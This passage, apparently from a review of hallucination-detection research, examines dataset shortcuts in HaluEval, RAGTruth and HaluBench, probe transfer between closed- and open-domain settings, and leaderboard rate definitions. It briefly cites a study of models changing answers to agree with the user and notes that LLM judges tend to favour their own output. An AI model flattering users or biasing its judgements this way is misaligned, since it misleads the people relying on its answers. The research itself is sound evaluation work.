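Here $r_{\text{hal}}$ is the hallucinated answer and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer. Tfidf turns a text into a list of word counts, with rare words weighted more heavily, and the cosine is 1 if two texts use the same words in the same proportions. TxtEmb's AUROC is 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. If a detector's AUROC is not at least 0.05 above TxtEmb's, Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute its success to the dataset.

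The formula is hard to reconcile with these results. As written, it gives the same score to a question's correct and hallucinated answers, so it can't distinguish them. Perhaps the baseline really compares the answer being checked with the reference. But then every correct answer that is itself the reference would score 1, and TxtEmb should be almost perfect on TruthfulQA too. It would also use information that no detector has in practice.

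HaluEval gives a correct and a hallucinated answer for each question, but a tester can show a detector one answer at a time. The warning therefore applies only to HaluEval studies that put both answers in one prompt.

Other work gives better evidence of shortcuts in HaluEval. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that the hallucinated answers in HaluEval tend to be longer than the clean ones, and that simple measures of length often match more sophisticated detectors on the paper's main datasets. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also tested DRIFT, their own probe, which uses the differences between a model's hidden states at several depths. Its AUROC was 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers and 0.62 when models wrote their own answers to the questions. Having models write the answers changes the errors as well as the prompt format, so the drop of 0.34 can't be attributed to the format alone. Their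 paper's tables also give three different scores for DRIFT on the supplied answers (0.96, 0.91 and 0.64).

### Can detectors find RAGTruth's hallucinations at all?

Hussain and Kantarcioglu claim that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, which they call an unsolved benchmark for detectors that use activations. But their table has two exceptions among the 21 methods with a score. PRISM gets 0.39, and a probe on how much the activations vary between ten answers gets 0.78. The text doesn't explain the 0.78, which would contradict the claim if it is right.

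The test set was also small, at a fifth of 500 sampled RAGTruth answers, 153 of which were apparently hallucinated. On about 31 hallucinated and 69 clean answers, a detector that guessed at random would have an AUROC between 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of samples. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.65 would score below 0.57 about one time in ten.

None of the 12 models wrote the RAGTruth answers, so the hidden states came from a model reading somebody else's text. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model's internal state reveals its own hallucinations. But reading another model's answers doesn't explain scores near chance, because other researchers have done it successfully:

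| Study | Answers written by | Hidden states from | Training answers | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu, SAPLMA | RAGTruth's generators | Llama-3.3-70B | 400 | 0.46 |
| Dubanowska and colleagues, linear probe | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B | at most 2,515 | 0.64–0.69 by task |
| *CORTEX*, SAPLMA | RAGTruth's generators | three open models | 4,530 | 0.81–0.89 on questions |
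| Rathmayr and colleagues, linear probe | RAGTruth's generators | four open models | 15,090 | 0.77–0.88 by task |

The comparison with *CORTEX* is the most direct, since it also uses SAPLMA on answers from outside models. The difference is most likely due to the number of training answers. DRIFT, for example, learned from only 400 answers with 49,164 features each. Rathmayr and colleagues found that even with 15,090 answers, a probe partly memorised its training data, and its AUROC was 0.09 to 0.20 higher on that data than on the test data. Reducing the hidden states to 512 features cut the gap to about 0.01.

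Some of the high scores in the table may still come from shortcuts. Dubanowska and colleagues list the hallucination rate for each generator on each task, and from these rates one can calculate the AUROC of a detector that knows only the task and the author of an answer. On the full dataset it is 0.84. Rathmayr and colleagues' pooled scores of 0.879 to 0.894 look much less impressive next to that figure. The task-by-task comparison is:

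| Task | Author alone (full dataset) | Rathmayr and colleagues' probes (test data) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 0.73 | 0.86–0.87 |
| Overviews | 0.85 | 0.86–0.88 |
| Summaries | 0.78 | 0.77–0.84 |

The probes clearly lead only on questions. The two columns cover different sets of answers, so small gaps mean little. Rathmayr and colleagues also report that one probe works for all six generators, and that leaving a generator out of training lowers the score by about 0.02. A detector can still use the task as a clue when scores are computed for a single generator, or the generator as a clue when they are computed for a single task. Dubanowska and colleagues' per-task scores each cover one task and one generator, so neither clue helps, which may partly explain why these scores are lower.

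Text classifiers provide further evidence that RAGTruth's hallucinations are detectable. Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, fine-tuned ModernBERT, a text-reading model with up to 396 million parameters, to label each token of an answer as supported or not. The larger version has these results on the test answers:

| Task | Share hallucinated | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if everything is flagged |
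| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 18% | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Overviews | 64% | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Summaries | 23% | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

The result for questions is the most convincing. A rule based only on which model wrote the answer could not have a precision above about 0.52, the hallucination rate of the worst generator in the full dataset, and LettuceDetect reaches 0.66. For overviews, flagging every one written by the four open models and none by OpenAI's gives a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.87 on the full dataset, almost the same as LettuceDetect's. This doesn't show that LettuceDetect recognises which model wrote an overview, and it must use other information to mark the hallucinated words with a character-level F1 of 0.60. But its high answer-level F1 on overviews is poor evidence that it compares them with the business records.

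RAGTruth is therefore hard for detectors, especially for a probe on a single generator's answers to a single task, but not impossible.

### What HaluBench contains

HaluBench is the other dataset that Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe as freely generated. On it, SAPLMA and DRIFT both have an AUROC of 0.91, which they take as evidence of a genuine signal inside the model. But most of its answers are not free answers at all. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, assembled it from six sources:

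| Source | Answers | Clean answers | Hallucinated answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HaluEval | 10,000 | Reference answers | ChatGPT's, written on instruction |
| DROP, COVID-QA, PubMedQA, FinanceBench | 1,000 each | Reference answers | Reference answers altered by GPT-4o |
| RAGTruth | 900 | Models' own | Models' own |

For the four sources in the second row, GPT-4o was asked to change the correct answer subtly so that it would be wrong but still look valid. In one example, the passage describes an American football game in which the Chiefs kicked a 42-yard field goal and the Rams a 41-yard one. The question asks which team kicked the longest field goal, and the altered answer is "Rams". People checked 50 examples from each source and agreed with 90% to 96% of the labels.

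Only the 900 RAGTruth answers, 6% of HaluBench, come from a model prompted to answer properly. In nearly all the rest, the clean answer is a reference and ChatGPT or GPT-4o wrote the hallucinated one, so a probe can succeed by recognising a model's phrasing. TxtEmb's AUROC on HaluBench is 0.77 in the main results, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu say elsewhere that it is at chance on both freely generated datasets. They also note that DRIFT transfers fairly well from HaluEval to HaluBench, with an AUROC of 0.725, but HaluEval supplies two thirds of HaluBench, so this is hardly a test on new data. The contrast between 0.91 on HaluBench and chance on RAGTruth is thus mostly one between injected and natural errors.

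Ravi and colleagues' own detector, Lynx, shows a similar divide. They fine-tuned Llama-3-70B on 2,400 examples from DROP, COVID-QA, PubMedQA and RAGTruth, half of them with altered answers. Accuracy before and after was:

| Test data | In training? | Llama-3-70B | Lynx |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | yes | 69.4% | 86.4% |
| COVID-QA | yes | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| PubMedQA | yes | 82.6% | 90.4% |
| FinanceBench | no | 72.7% | 81.4% |
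| HaluEval | no | 87.0% | 88.4% |
| RAGTruth | yes | 83.8% | 80.2% |

Lynx's training carried over to FinanceBench, which covers a new subject but has the same kind of altered answers. Accuracy fell on RAGTruth, where the errors are natural, even though RAGTruth supplied a quarter of the training examples. Only 160 of the 900 RAGTruth answers are hallucinated, so a detector that never flags anything would be right 82.2% of the time, more often than Lynx. When Ravi and colleagues added 2,000 more RAGTruth examples to the training data, accuracy on RAGTruth rose to 85.8%.

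### Checks for a new dataset

The creators of a dataset can look for shortcuts before anyone tests a detector on it. They can train a simple classifier on features that don't show whether the context supports the answer, such as the task, the author and the length of the answer, and publish its score as a baseline. In RAGTruth, Rathmayr and colleagues found that length alone has an AUROC of 0.71 on questions but is close to chance on overviews and summaries. Length is partly a legitimate clue, but a detector that relies on it isn't checking the answer against the context. Another useful baseline is a classifier that sees the answer without the context. If it does well, the labels can be predicted from the wording of the answers. For white-box detectors, Dubanowska and colleagues recommend adding a plain linear probe as a baseline.

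Researchers should report results for each task, and for each combination of task and generator if both affect the hallucination rate. This requires enough hallucinated and clean answers in every group. Llama-2-7B's 27 clean overviews are too few to show whether a detector is weak or no better than chance. If extra labelling is too expensive, researchers can restrict the within-generator AUROC to pairs of answers that also share a task, which at least stops detectors from using task or generator as a clue to raise the overall score.

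Dubanowska and colleagues also want every detector trained or tuned on one dataset and tested on another, including methods that need no labels but have settings to choose. The two datasets should not share sources. HaluBench contains parts of HaluEval and RAGTruth, so it is a poor test for a detector trained on either, and TRIVIA+ shares DROP and COVID-QA with HaluBench. The datasets should also follow the same labelling rules, since a drop in the score could otherwise come from the labels. It helps to report AUROC from the raw scores alongside F1 at the original threshold. If only F1 falls sharply, setting a new threshold with a modest number of labelled answers may be enough. If AUROC falls sharply too, the detector has to be retrained, which may still be worthwhile for a company that can label its own answers.

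## Why detecting unsupported claims differs from detecting false ones

A company that retrains a detector on its own documents may hope that the detector will also catch false claims about the world. But support and truth can come apart in two ways, as the Forth Bridge example shows:

| | True | False |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported | The context gives 1890. Answer: "It opened in 1890." | The context misprints the year as 1898. Answer: "It opened in 1898." |
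| Unsupported | The context does not name the designers. Answer: "John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed it." | The context gives 1890. Answer: "It opened in 1898." |

A closed-domain label depends on whether the source supports a claim, while a fact-checker's label depends on whether the claim is true. Only the closed-domain rule counts the claim about the designers as a hallucination, because it is true but missing from the source. The misprinted year does appear in the source, so only a fact-checker would mark it as wrong.

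True but unsupported claims are common enough that RAGTruth has a tag for statements that may be true. When the goal is to find falsehoods, flagging these claims can produce many false positives. Valjakka and colleagues ran an entailment model on 300 quiz answers from Llama-3-8B, using the short reference answers as the context. A human annotator judging factual correctness had marked about 134 answers as hallucinated. The model missed only one of those, but it also flagged 155 of the roughly 166 correct answers.

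*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) isolates correct but unsupported answers by pairing each question with two contexts that differ only in the key information needed to answer it. If a model answers correctly without that information, it probably relied on its memory.

A supported claim is false only when its source is wrong. In *From Architecture to Output* (2026), language models repeated false facts that the researchers had planted in the context. A source can also go out of date. Belikova and Rykov's notation gives world knowledge a date, and by that standard a page accurate in 2020 can support a claim that is false today.

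### What detectors can use without a context

Without the context, an entailment model can only compare the answer with the question, and a question rarely implies its answer. Fine-tuned classifiers such as LettuceDetect have the same problem because they were trained to detect whether a passage supports the answer.

An LLM judge can still give a verdict without a source text, but it has to rely on information from its training. Friel and Sanyal therefore made two versions of ChainPoll that differ only in the prompt, Adherence for closed-domain hallucinations and Correctness for open-domain ones. Adherence mainly tests the judge's reading comprehension, while Correctness also tests its factual knowledge. A judge with perfect reading comprehension can still miss a false claim if it learned the same error as the generator.

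Consistency methods run the same way with or without a context, but disagreement between runs has a different cause in each case. It suggests that the generator had trouble finding or combining information in the context if there was one, and recalling a fact if there wasn't.

Some white-box methods stop working on open-domain questions, which come without a source text. ReDeEP's context score needs context tokens, and LUMINA needs retrieved documents that it can swap for random ones. *The Map of Misbelief* proposes averaging the attention from each new word to the input, on the theory that low attention means the model is relying on its memory. The model is supposed to rely on its memory for open-domain questions, so low attention there is not a sign of hallucination.

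A plain probe on hidden states still produces a score, but its training may not have covered the relevant errors. HalluRAG's facts were new to the models, so Ridder and Schilling's probes could learn to detect made-up answers and misread passages, but they had few chances to learn to detect facts that a model had seen in training and recalled incorrectly. Such recall errors are a large part of the open-domain problem.

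### False beliefs that never vary

Consistency checks can't catch a wrong answer that a model gives on every run. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains how such answers can arise. A model asked for the birthplace of an obscure person has little to go on and may guess Portland. Asked where Barack Obama was born, it may answer Chicago every time because it strongly associates the two names, which often appear together in its training data.

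In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if 15 further answers to the same question all mean the same as the original wrong answer. They tested semantic entropy, which groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. Across four models and two sets of questions, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The second result follows almost from the definition, because the entropy is zero when every answer agrees, and no correct answer can score lower.

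Other methods also did worse on self-consistent errors, though the drop was smaller. Probes trained and tested on the same set of questions had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 on these errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on other errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers to which the model gave very high probability, where self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B.

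In *HACK* (2025), models were highly certain in between 9% and 43% of their hallucinations about facts they knew, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Tan and colleagues found that, compared with smaller models, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones. If that trend continues, consistency checks will miss a growing share of errors.

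When a generator consistently misreads a context, a judge or an entailment model can still catch the mistake. Without a context, another model may help, because consistent errors often differ between models. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues raised the AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors about science from 0.825 to 0.879 by adding a probe on Llama-3.1-70B, which is given the finished answer. The Llama probe alone reached 0.874, so most of the benefit may come from using a larger model with more knowledge.

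*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) tested several detectors that have no access to outside information. Their scores were better at separating stable answers from those that changed with the prompt's wording than at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Fetching the evidence first

There is a good argument that closed-domain results carry over to open-domain detection. To check a claim about the world, a system can search for evidence, put what it finds in the context, and run a closed-domain detector, so a better detector improves the whole system.

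The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the search adds errors that a closed-domain test does not measure. Suppose that the search finds evidence for 80% of true claims. The detector wrongly flags 10% of those, as it did in its closed-domain test, and it flags 90% of claims for which the search found nothing. For 1,000 true claims, this gives:

| Search result | True claims | Wrongly flagged |
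| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence found | 800 | 80 |
| No evidence found | 200 | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | 260 |

The system flags 26% of true claims, compared with 10% in the closed-domain test. In general, if $r$ is the share of true claims for which the search finds evidence, $f$ the share of those that the detector flags, and $u$ the share it flags when there is no evidence, then

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = r f + (1-r)u$$

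Halving $f$ to 5% would lower the total only to 22%, while raising $r$ to 90% would lower it to 18%. Even if the detector made no mistakes when it had the evidence, the total would still be 18%. If one claim in ten is false and the detector catches 90% of false claims in both settings, precision also falls, from 0.50 in the closed-domain test to 0.28 with the search.

The 80% is illustrative but realistic. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) tested searches on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. A search that matched both keywords and meaning found the complete evidence for 54 of 66 claims, or 82%. A keyword search found it for 43, or 65%, and at that rate the system in the example would flag 38% of true claims. All 66 claims had known evidence, so searches probably find complete evidence for a smaller share of claims in general.

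The 90% may be too pessimistic for some judges. In the FEVER test, verdicts based on keyword search were no less accurate, although the search found complete evidence for 11 fewer claims. Partial evidence may have been enough, or the model may have already known the answer. But a judge that fills gaps from memory is no longer acting as a closed-domain detector, and its closed-domain score doesn't measure how good its memory is.

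A system could also report "no evidence found" instead of flagging the claim. In the example, it would then wrongly flag 8% of true claims and leave 20% undecided. But it would also leave some made-up claims undecided. If a model names the manufacturer of a nonexistent medicine, there may be no page that contradicts the claim.

When a model does its own searching, it may not read the evidence available to it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested language models on sports claims that had gone out of date. Gemma-4-31b accepted the outdated claim in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the right page in a list of search results, and in none when the same page was in the prompt. It had opened no page in any of the 14 failures. Gpt-oss-20b made the error in 11 of 47 cases when it had to search and in 1 of 50 with the page in the prompt. A closed-domain test resembles the condition with the page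 in the prompt, so these two models would score nearly perfectly and the test would miss their main weakness. The much smaller qwen3-8b accepted 8 of 49 outdated claims with the page in the prompt, compared with 16 when it had to search, so it had trouble both finding the evidence and using it.

The calculation also holds only if the evidence is right. If a search returns a page that wrongly dates the Forth Bridge to 1898, a perfect closed-domain detector will accept 1898 and flag 1890. If one page gives 1890 and another gives 1898, a detector that accepts any claim supported by at least one page will accept both years, and a detector that rejects any claim contradicted by a page will flag both. To choose correctly, the system has to judge which page is more reliable or more recent. Most closed-domain datasets don't test this, because their claims are labelled as if the context were correct.

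### A shared signal inside the model

A second argument for carrying results over is that a model may be in a similar internal state whenever it makes something up, whether it is filling a gap in a document or in its memory. A probe trained on closed-domain errors would then learn to recognise uncertainty in general, so it would also work without a context.

Some results suggest that signals used to detect false claims may also help detect unsupported ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on simple true and false statements, such as facts about cities and chemical elements. The probes also worked on questions with a supporting passage and on summaries of news articles. *H-Neurons* (2025) identified a small set of neurons (single units in the network) whose activity predicts errors on trivia, biomedical questions and questions about things that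 do not exist.

Neither result is conclusive. All three kinds of question in *H-Neurons* are open-domain. Bao, Zhang and colleagues used passages about science and general knowledge, where the supported answer is normally also the true one, so a probe that responded only to truth could pass their test without using the passage. In the summarisation test, the faithful summaries came from the original dataset and the unfaithful ones from a collection of annotated hallucinations, so the probe may have picked up differences in style. Bao, Zhang and colleagues call grounding in a context fundamentally different from factual correctness, since a model may faithfully follow a false context.

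Two papers also provide evidence against a single hallucination signal. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that the neurons that predict hallucination differ between subject areas. *RAGognizer* (2026) tested detectors with and without a context and concluded that closed-domain and open-domain signals overlap but are not identical.

Cheang and colleagues argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. They had Llama-3-8B complete factual sentences, then blocked its attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If a wrong answer depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, they classed it as an error of association, such as answering Chicago because it is linked to Obama. A probe on the last token distinguished these errors from correct answers with an AUROC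 of 0.69, compared with 0.93 for other errors. Word probabilities scored 0.49 and 0.86 on the same two comparisons.

Errors of association made up 29% of the errors about the most popular third of subjects, but about 1% of those about the least popular third. An uncertainty signal would therefore be least useful on the subjects people probably ask about most.

The same weakness should appear in closed-domain work. A model that replaces the founding date in its context with one it learned well in training may show no sign of uncertainty, because it recalls that date with confidence. If the two settings share a signal, it probably detects cases where the model has no relevant information, but misses confident errors in both.

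To test the argument fairly, researchers would train a probe only on closed-domain errors, using recent or fictional facts so that the model can't answer from memory, and then run it on the same model's open-domain answers. If the probe ranked false answers above true ones on similar questions, and did this better than word probabilities or answer length, that would confirm it had learned something useful in both settings. The test should include contexts with false information, because only in those contexts would judging an answer by its support and judging it by its truth give opposite results.

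A probe's failure to transfer would be harder to interpret, because it would not prove that no shared signal exists. The training data may have led the probe to a narrower one. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of true and false statement, including logical, fictional and ethical ones. Each probe worked on the other kinds, but did little better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) when the model had changed its answer to agree with the user. But a single probe trained on all the data did well in all of these cases.

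A joint probe can also succeed by adding two unrelated signals together, so its success isn't proof either. Ying and colleagues use a more informative technique, which erases from the activations everything a linear probe could use to predict a given label. Researchers could erase the label for closed-domain errors this way, then train a new probe on open-domain ones. If the new probe did as well as one trained on the original activations, any signal the two kinds of error share would add nothing to open-domain detection, and the argument would fail in practice. If its performance fell to chance, the open-domain signal would depend on information that also predicts closed-domain errors. Even then, finding the shared part might require open-domain labels, as it did for the joint probe, and a closed-domain score alone would not show that a detector had found it.

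### What follows from a closed-domain score alone

A detector's closed-domain score also measures how well it finds false claims if the context is accurate and contains every relevant fact, as a current timetable does when it lists every train from a station. A claim is then true exactly when the context supports it, so labels for unsupported claims match labels for false ones, and the detector's results on those answers are the same with either set.

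If the context is accurate but incomplete, logic still gives a limit. Accurate text can't support a false claim, so every false claim is also unsupported. Let $s$ be the share of unsupported claims that the detector catches and $q$ the share of unsupported claims that are false. Then

$$\text{share of false claims missed} \le \frac{1-s}{q}$$

If half of all unsupported claims are false, a detector that catches 90% of the unsupported claims misses at most 20% of the false ones. It reaches that limit when every claim it misses is false. If only one unsupported claim in ten is false, the limit is 100%, so the detector could miss every false claim. Closed-domain labels do not record what share of unsupported claims is false, so someone has to check those claims against the facts to find it.

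Both conclusions apply only when the detector has the context. A closed-domain score can also supply $f$ in the false-alarm formula if the evidence the search returns resembles the test contexts. Prompts with irrelevant passages, like those in HalluRAG, can help estimate $u$ if researchers run the detector on true claims. But $r$ depends on the search engine and the claims, and estimating it requires claims about the world whose truth is known.

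Open-domain data is also needed to show that a detector works without context, or that the best closed-domain detector is still the best without context. Thresholds need to be checked on open-domain data too, because one chosen to catch misread passages may be much too strict or too lenient for misremembered facts.

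## Whether closed-domain results predict open-domain results

People may want to use closed-domain results to predict whether a detector that does well with a context also does well without one, or whether a generator that keeps to a supplied document also makes few false claims from memory. The evidence is moderately encouraging for detectors but weak for generators.

### Detector rankings with and without a context

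RealHall provided an early comparison in 2023, because Friel and Sanyal ran six detectors on both its closed and its open half. The open half contains trivia questions from TriviaQA and requests that people wrote for Open Assistant, a chatbot project. The average AUROCs were:

| Detector | Closed half | Open half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChainPoll | 0.789 | 0.772 |
| SelfCheckGPT (BERTScore) | 0.675 | 0.670 |
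| SelfCheckGPT (n-gram) | 0.652 | 0.636 |
| G-Eval | 0.584 | 0.574 |
| GPTScore | 0.558 | 0.489 |
| Pseudo-entropy | 0.535 | 0.565 |

The two versions of SelfCheckGPT differ in how they compare repeated answers. G-Eval uses a language model to rate an answer from 1 to 5, and pseudo-entropy estimates a model's uncertainty about each word.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. If $d_i$ is the difference between detector $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of detectors, then

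$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here only the last two detectors swap places, so the correlation is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94.

However, the averages hide large differences between datasets. The six detectors rank quite differently on the two closed datasets, COVID-QA and DROP, with a correlation of only 0.37. For instance, the n-gram version of SelfCheckGPT is fifth on COVID-QA and second on DROP. The four pairs of one closed and one open dataset have correlations between 0.60 and 0.89. The ranking therefore changed less between closed and open datasets than between the two closed ones, though with six detectors this could easily be chance.

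ChainPoll came first on all four datasets, but it used one prompt for the closed-domain datasets and another for the open-domain ones. Most of the answers came from gpt-3.5-turbo, which ChainPoll also uses as its judge. Friel and Sanyal, who developed ChainPoll, work for Galileo, whose commercial platform includes it.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, with 16 detectors and 17 datasets that range from trivia to code and tool use. Its main results cover four fairly small open models. GPT-4o mini labelled each answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and abstentions did not count. Four datasets are especially useful here. TriviaQA and TruthfulQA contain questions without a context, while RAGTruth and XSum, a set of articles to summarise, include one.

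The correlations below are new calculations from the published AUROCs. They cover 17 detectors because SelfCheckGPT again has two versions.

| Generator | TriviaQA and RAGTruth (open, closed) | TriviaQA and TruthfulQA (both open) | RAGTruth and XSum (both closed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
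| Qwen3-14B | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.24 |

The average correlation is 0.57 between the settings, 0.52 within open-domain work and 0.41 within closed-domain work. As in RealHall, adding or removing the context reorders the detectors no more than changing the dataset within a setting does. The individual correlations are imprecise, since with 17 detectors a value of 0.57 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.8. Many detectors are also close to chance on XSum, so their order there is partly noise.

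Some detectors rank very differently on TriviaQA and RAGTruth. One prompts the generator to judge whether its own answer is right. For Qwen3-14B, it ranks fifth on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.861, and fourteenth on RAGTruth, with 0.540. SAR, which combines the probabilities of repeated answers with their similarity in meaning, has an AUROC of about 0.75 on both datasets but ranks tenth on TriviaQA and third on RAGTruth.

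The best detectors are more stable. MIND, a small network that reads the generator's last-layer hidden states, ranks first on both datasets for both Qwen models. The detector with the highest AUROC on RAGTruth is within 0.033 of the best detector's AUROC on TriviaQA for every generator.

But the four winners are all probes Li and colleagues trained separately on each dataset, so the result shows that the same kind of probe can work in both settings if somebody has labels for both. A team with no open-domain labels would have to rely on the ten detectors that need no training. Their correlations between TriviaQA and RAGTruth are 0.87, 0.06, 0.54 and 0.14, in the order of the table. A team that chose the best of the ten on RAGTruth would lose between 0.01 and 0.11 in AUROC on TriviaQA.

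Detectors' scores may not carry over even if their ranking is stable. With Llama-3.1-8B, 16 of the 17 detectors have a lower AUROC on RAGTruth than on TriviaQA. The version of SelfCheckGPT that uses an entailment model drops from 0.920 on TriviaQA to 0.713 on RAGTruth.

OpenHalDet's labels may make the closed-domain and open-domain settings look more alike than they are. On every dataset, including those with a context, GPT-4o mini compares answers with a list of acceptable answers. A closed-domain label therefore depends partly on whether the answer is correct, not only on whether the context supports it.

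The second concern is the direction of the scores. None of the AUROCs for the four main generators is below 0.50, although many detectors are near chance and some should fall below it by accident. Li and colleagues mention a common rule for orienting scores, which apparently reverses a detector's scores when its AUROC would otherwise be below 0.50. If so, a signal that rises with hallucination when there is a context and falls with hallucination when there is none would look useful in both settings. A team that set the direction on closed-domain data would then tend to flag correct answers as hallucinations in open-domain work.

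OpenHalDet also doesn't test transfer. Li and colleagues train each probe on 60% of a dataset and test it on another 20% of the same dataset. Agreement between rankings can't replace a transfer test, since probes trained on RAGTruth fell to about chance on SQuAD, another dataset with contexts. But OpenHalDet's pipeline saves the generator's hidden states for every answer, so anyone who has run it could train a probe on a model's RAGTruth answers and test it on the same model's TriviaQA answers without generating new text.

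### The same models with a document and from memory

For generators, the most direct comparison comes from Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of tests from Google. They ran the same 15 models on several tasks, three of which are relevant here:

- **Grounding:** The model gets a document of up to 32,000 tokens and must use nothing else. A response passes only if every claim is supported and it properly addresses the request.
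- **Parametric:** The model answers 2,104 short questions from memory. Wikipedia contains all the answers, but five open models had failed every question.
- **Search:** The model answers 1,884 harder questions using a search engine.

The table lists seven of the models. The last two columns are calculated from each model's accuracy and the share of questions it declined to answer.

| Model | Grounding accuracy | Accuracy from memory | Declined | Wrong, as share of all questions | Wrong, as share of questions not answered correctly |
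| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 63% | 2% | 35% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 31% | 5% | 64% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 56% | 13% | 31% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69% | 76% | 1% | 22% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | 31% | 14% | 55% | 80% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58% | 16% | 68% | 16% | 20% |
| o3 | 36% | 57% | 2% | 41% | 96% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 differ in accuracy by seven points when given a document and by 46 points when answering from memory. OpenAI's o3 ranks fourth of the 15 models from memory but second to last with a document. Across all 15, the rank correlation between the two accuracies is 0.28, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.69, so the data are compatible with both no relationship and a fairly strong one. The interval is also too narrow, because it was calculated as if the models were independent, although they come from only four developers.

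Accuracy from memory is also a poor measure of hallucination because it counts a refusal as a failure. GPT-5 mini answers 16% of the questions correctly, but it declines most of the others and gives a false answer to only 16%, the lowest share of any model. Ranking the models by their share of false answers instead raises the correlation with grounding to 0.43 (−0.11 to 0.77), while ranking them by the last column lowers it to 0.05 (−0.47 to 0.55). Whether grounded generators hallucinate less in general may therefore depend on how hallucination is measured, though the three intervals overlap so much that the differences could be chance.

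*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) suggests a reason closed-domain and open-domain results might differ. A test with a supplied context partly measures whether a model obeys the instruction to use only that context. A knowledgeable model that adds background information would do badly on such a test, but might do very well when answering from memory.

Across all 15 models, grounding scores barely correlate with search scores (0.04), even though a model using a search engine also has to read and use what it finds. But Cheng and colleagues built the search test partly by removing questions that Gemini models could answer, including all those that Gemini 2.5 Flash got right without searching. This probably explains why the two Gemini 2.5 models rank first and second on grounding but thirteenth and last on search. Without those two models, grounding has a correlation of 0.54 with search and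 0.18 with accuracy from memory. This is weak evidence, because the models were left out after the results were known, but it fits the idea that reading a supplied page and reading a retrieved one are more like each other than like recalling a fact.

The grounding scores are themselves the verdicts of closed-domain detectors, in this case two LLM judges. Cheng and colleagues tested the judges on 320 responses that people had rated. From the reported precision and recall, one can work out what each judge did:

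| Judge | Caught, of 68 ungrounded responses | Wrongly failed, of 252 grounded responses | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 72% |
| *Passing every response* | *0* | *0* | *79%* |

Both judges were less accurate than a judge that passed every response would have been, though that judge would catch no hallucinations. If their mistakes affected all generators equally, the ranking would mostly hold. But language models tend to favour their own output, and these two judges rank second and third on the test they score. Cheng and colleagues average the two verdicts to reduce this bias. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini come last, so the judges don't favour every model from their own developers.

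### What each hallucination rate counts

Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, publishes a leaderboard of how often models hallucinate when summarising more than 7,700 articles. Vectara prompts the models to use only the passage and not to infer anything. Its own detector, HHEM, scores each summary between 0 and 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. The rate excludes articles that a model declines to summarise, so Vectara also reports the share of articles summarised.

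When Vectara launched this version in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the 15 models at answering from memory in the FACTS tests, had a rate of 13.6% and didn't make the top 25. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 also had rates above 10%.

For open-domain questions, a prominent rate comes from Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*. They designed the test to measure both what a model knows and whether it abstains when it doesn't know. Its questions cover fields such as law, health and software engineering, and the model gets no context. The hallucination rate is

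$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This formula measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, so it excludes correct answers.

Suppose that two generators each receive 1,000 questions and 1,000 articles, and that their results happen to be the same on both tasks:

| | Generator A | Generator B |
| --- | --- | --- |
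| Correct or faithful | 700 | 940 |
| Wrong or hallucinated | 60 | 60 |
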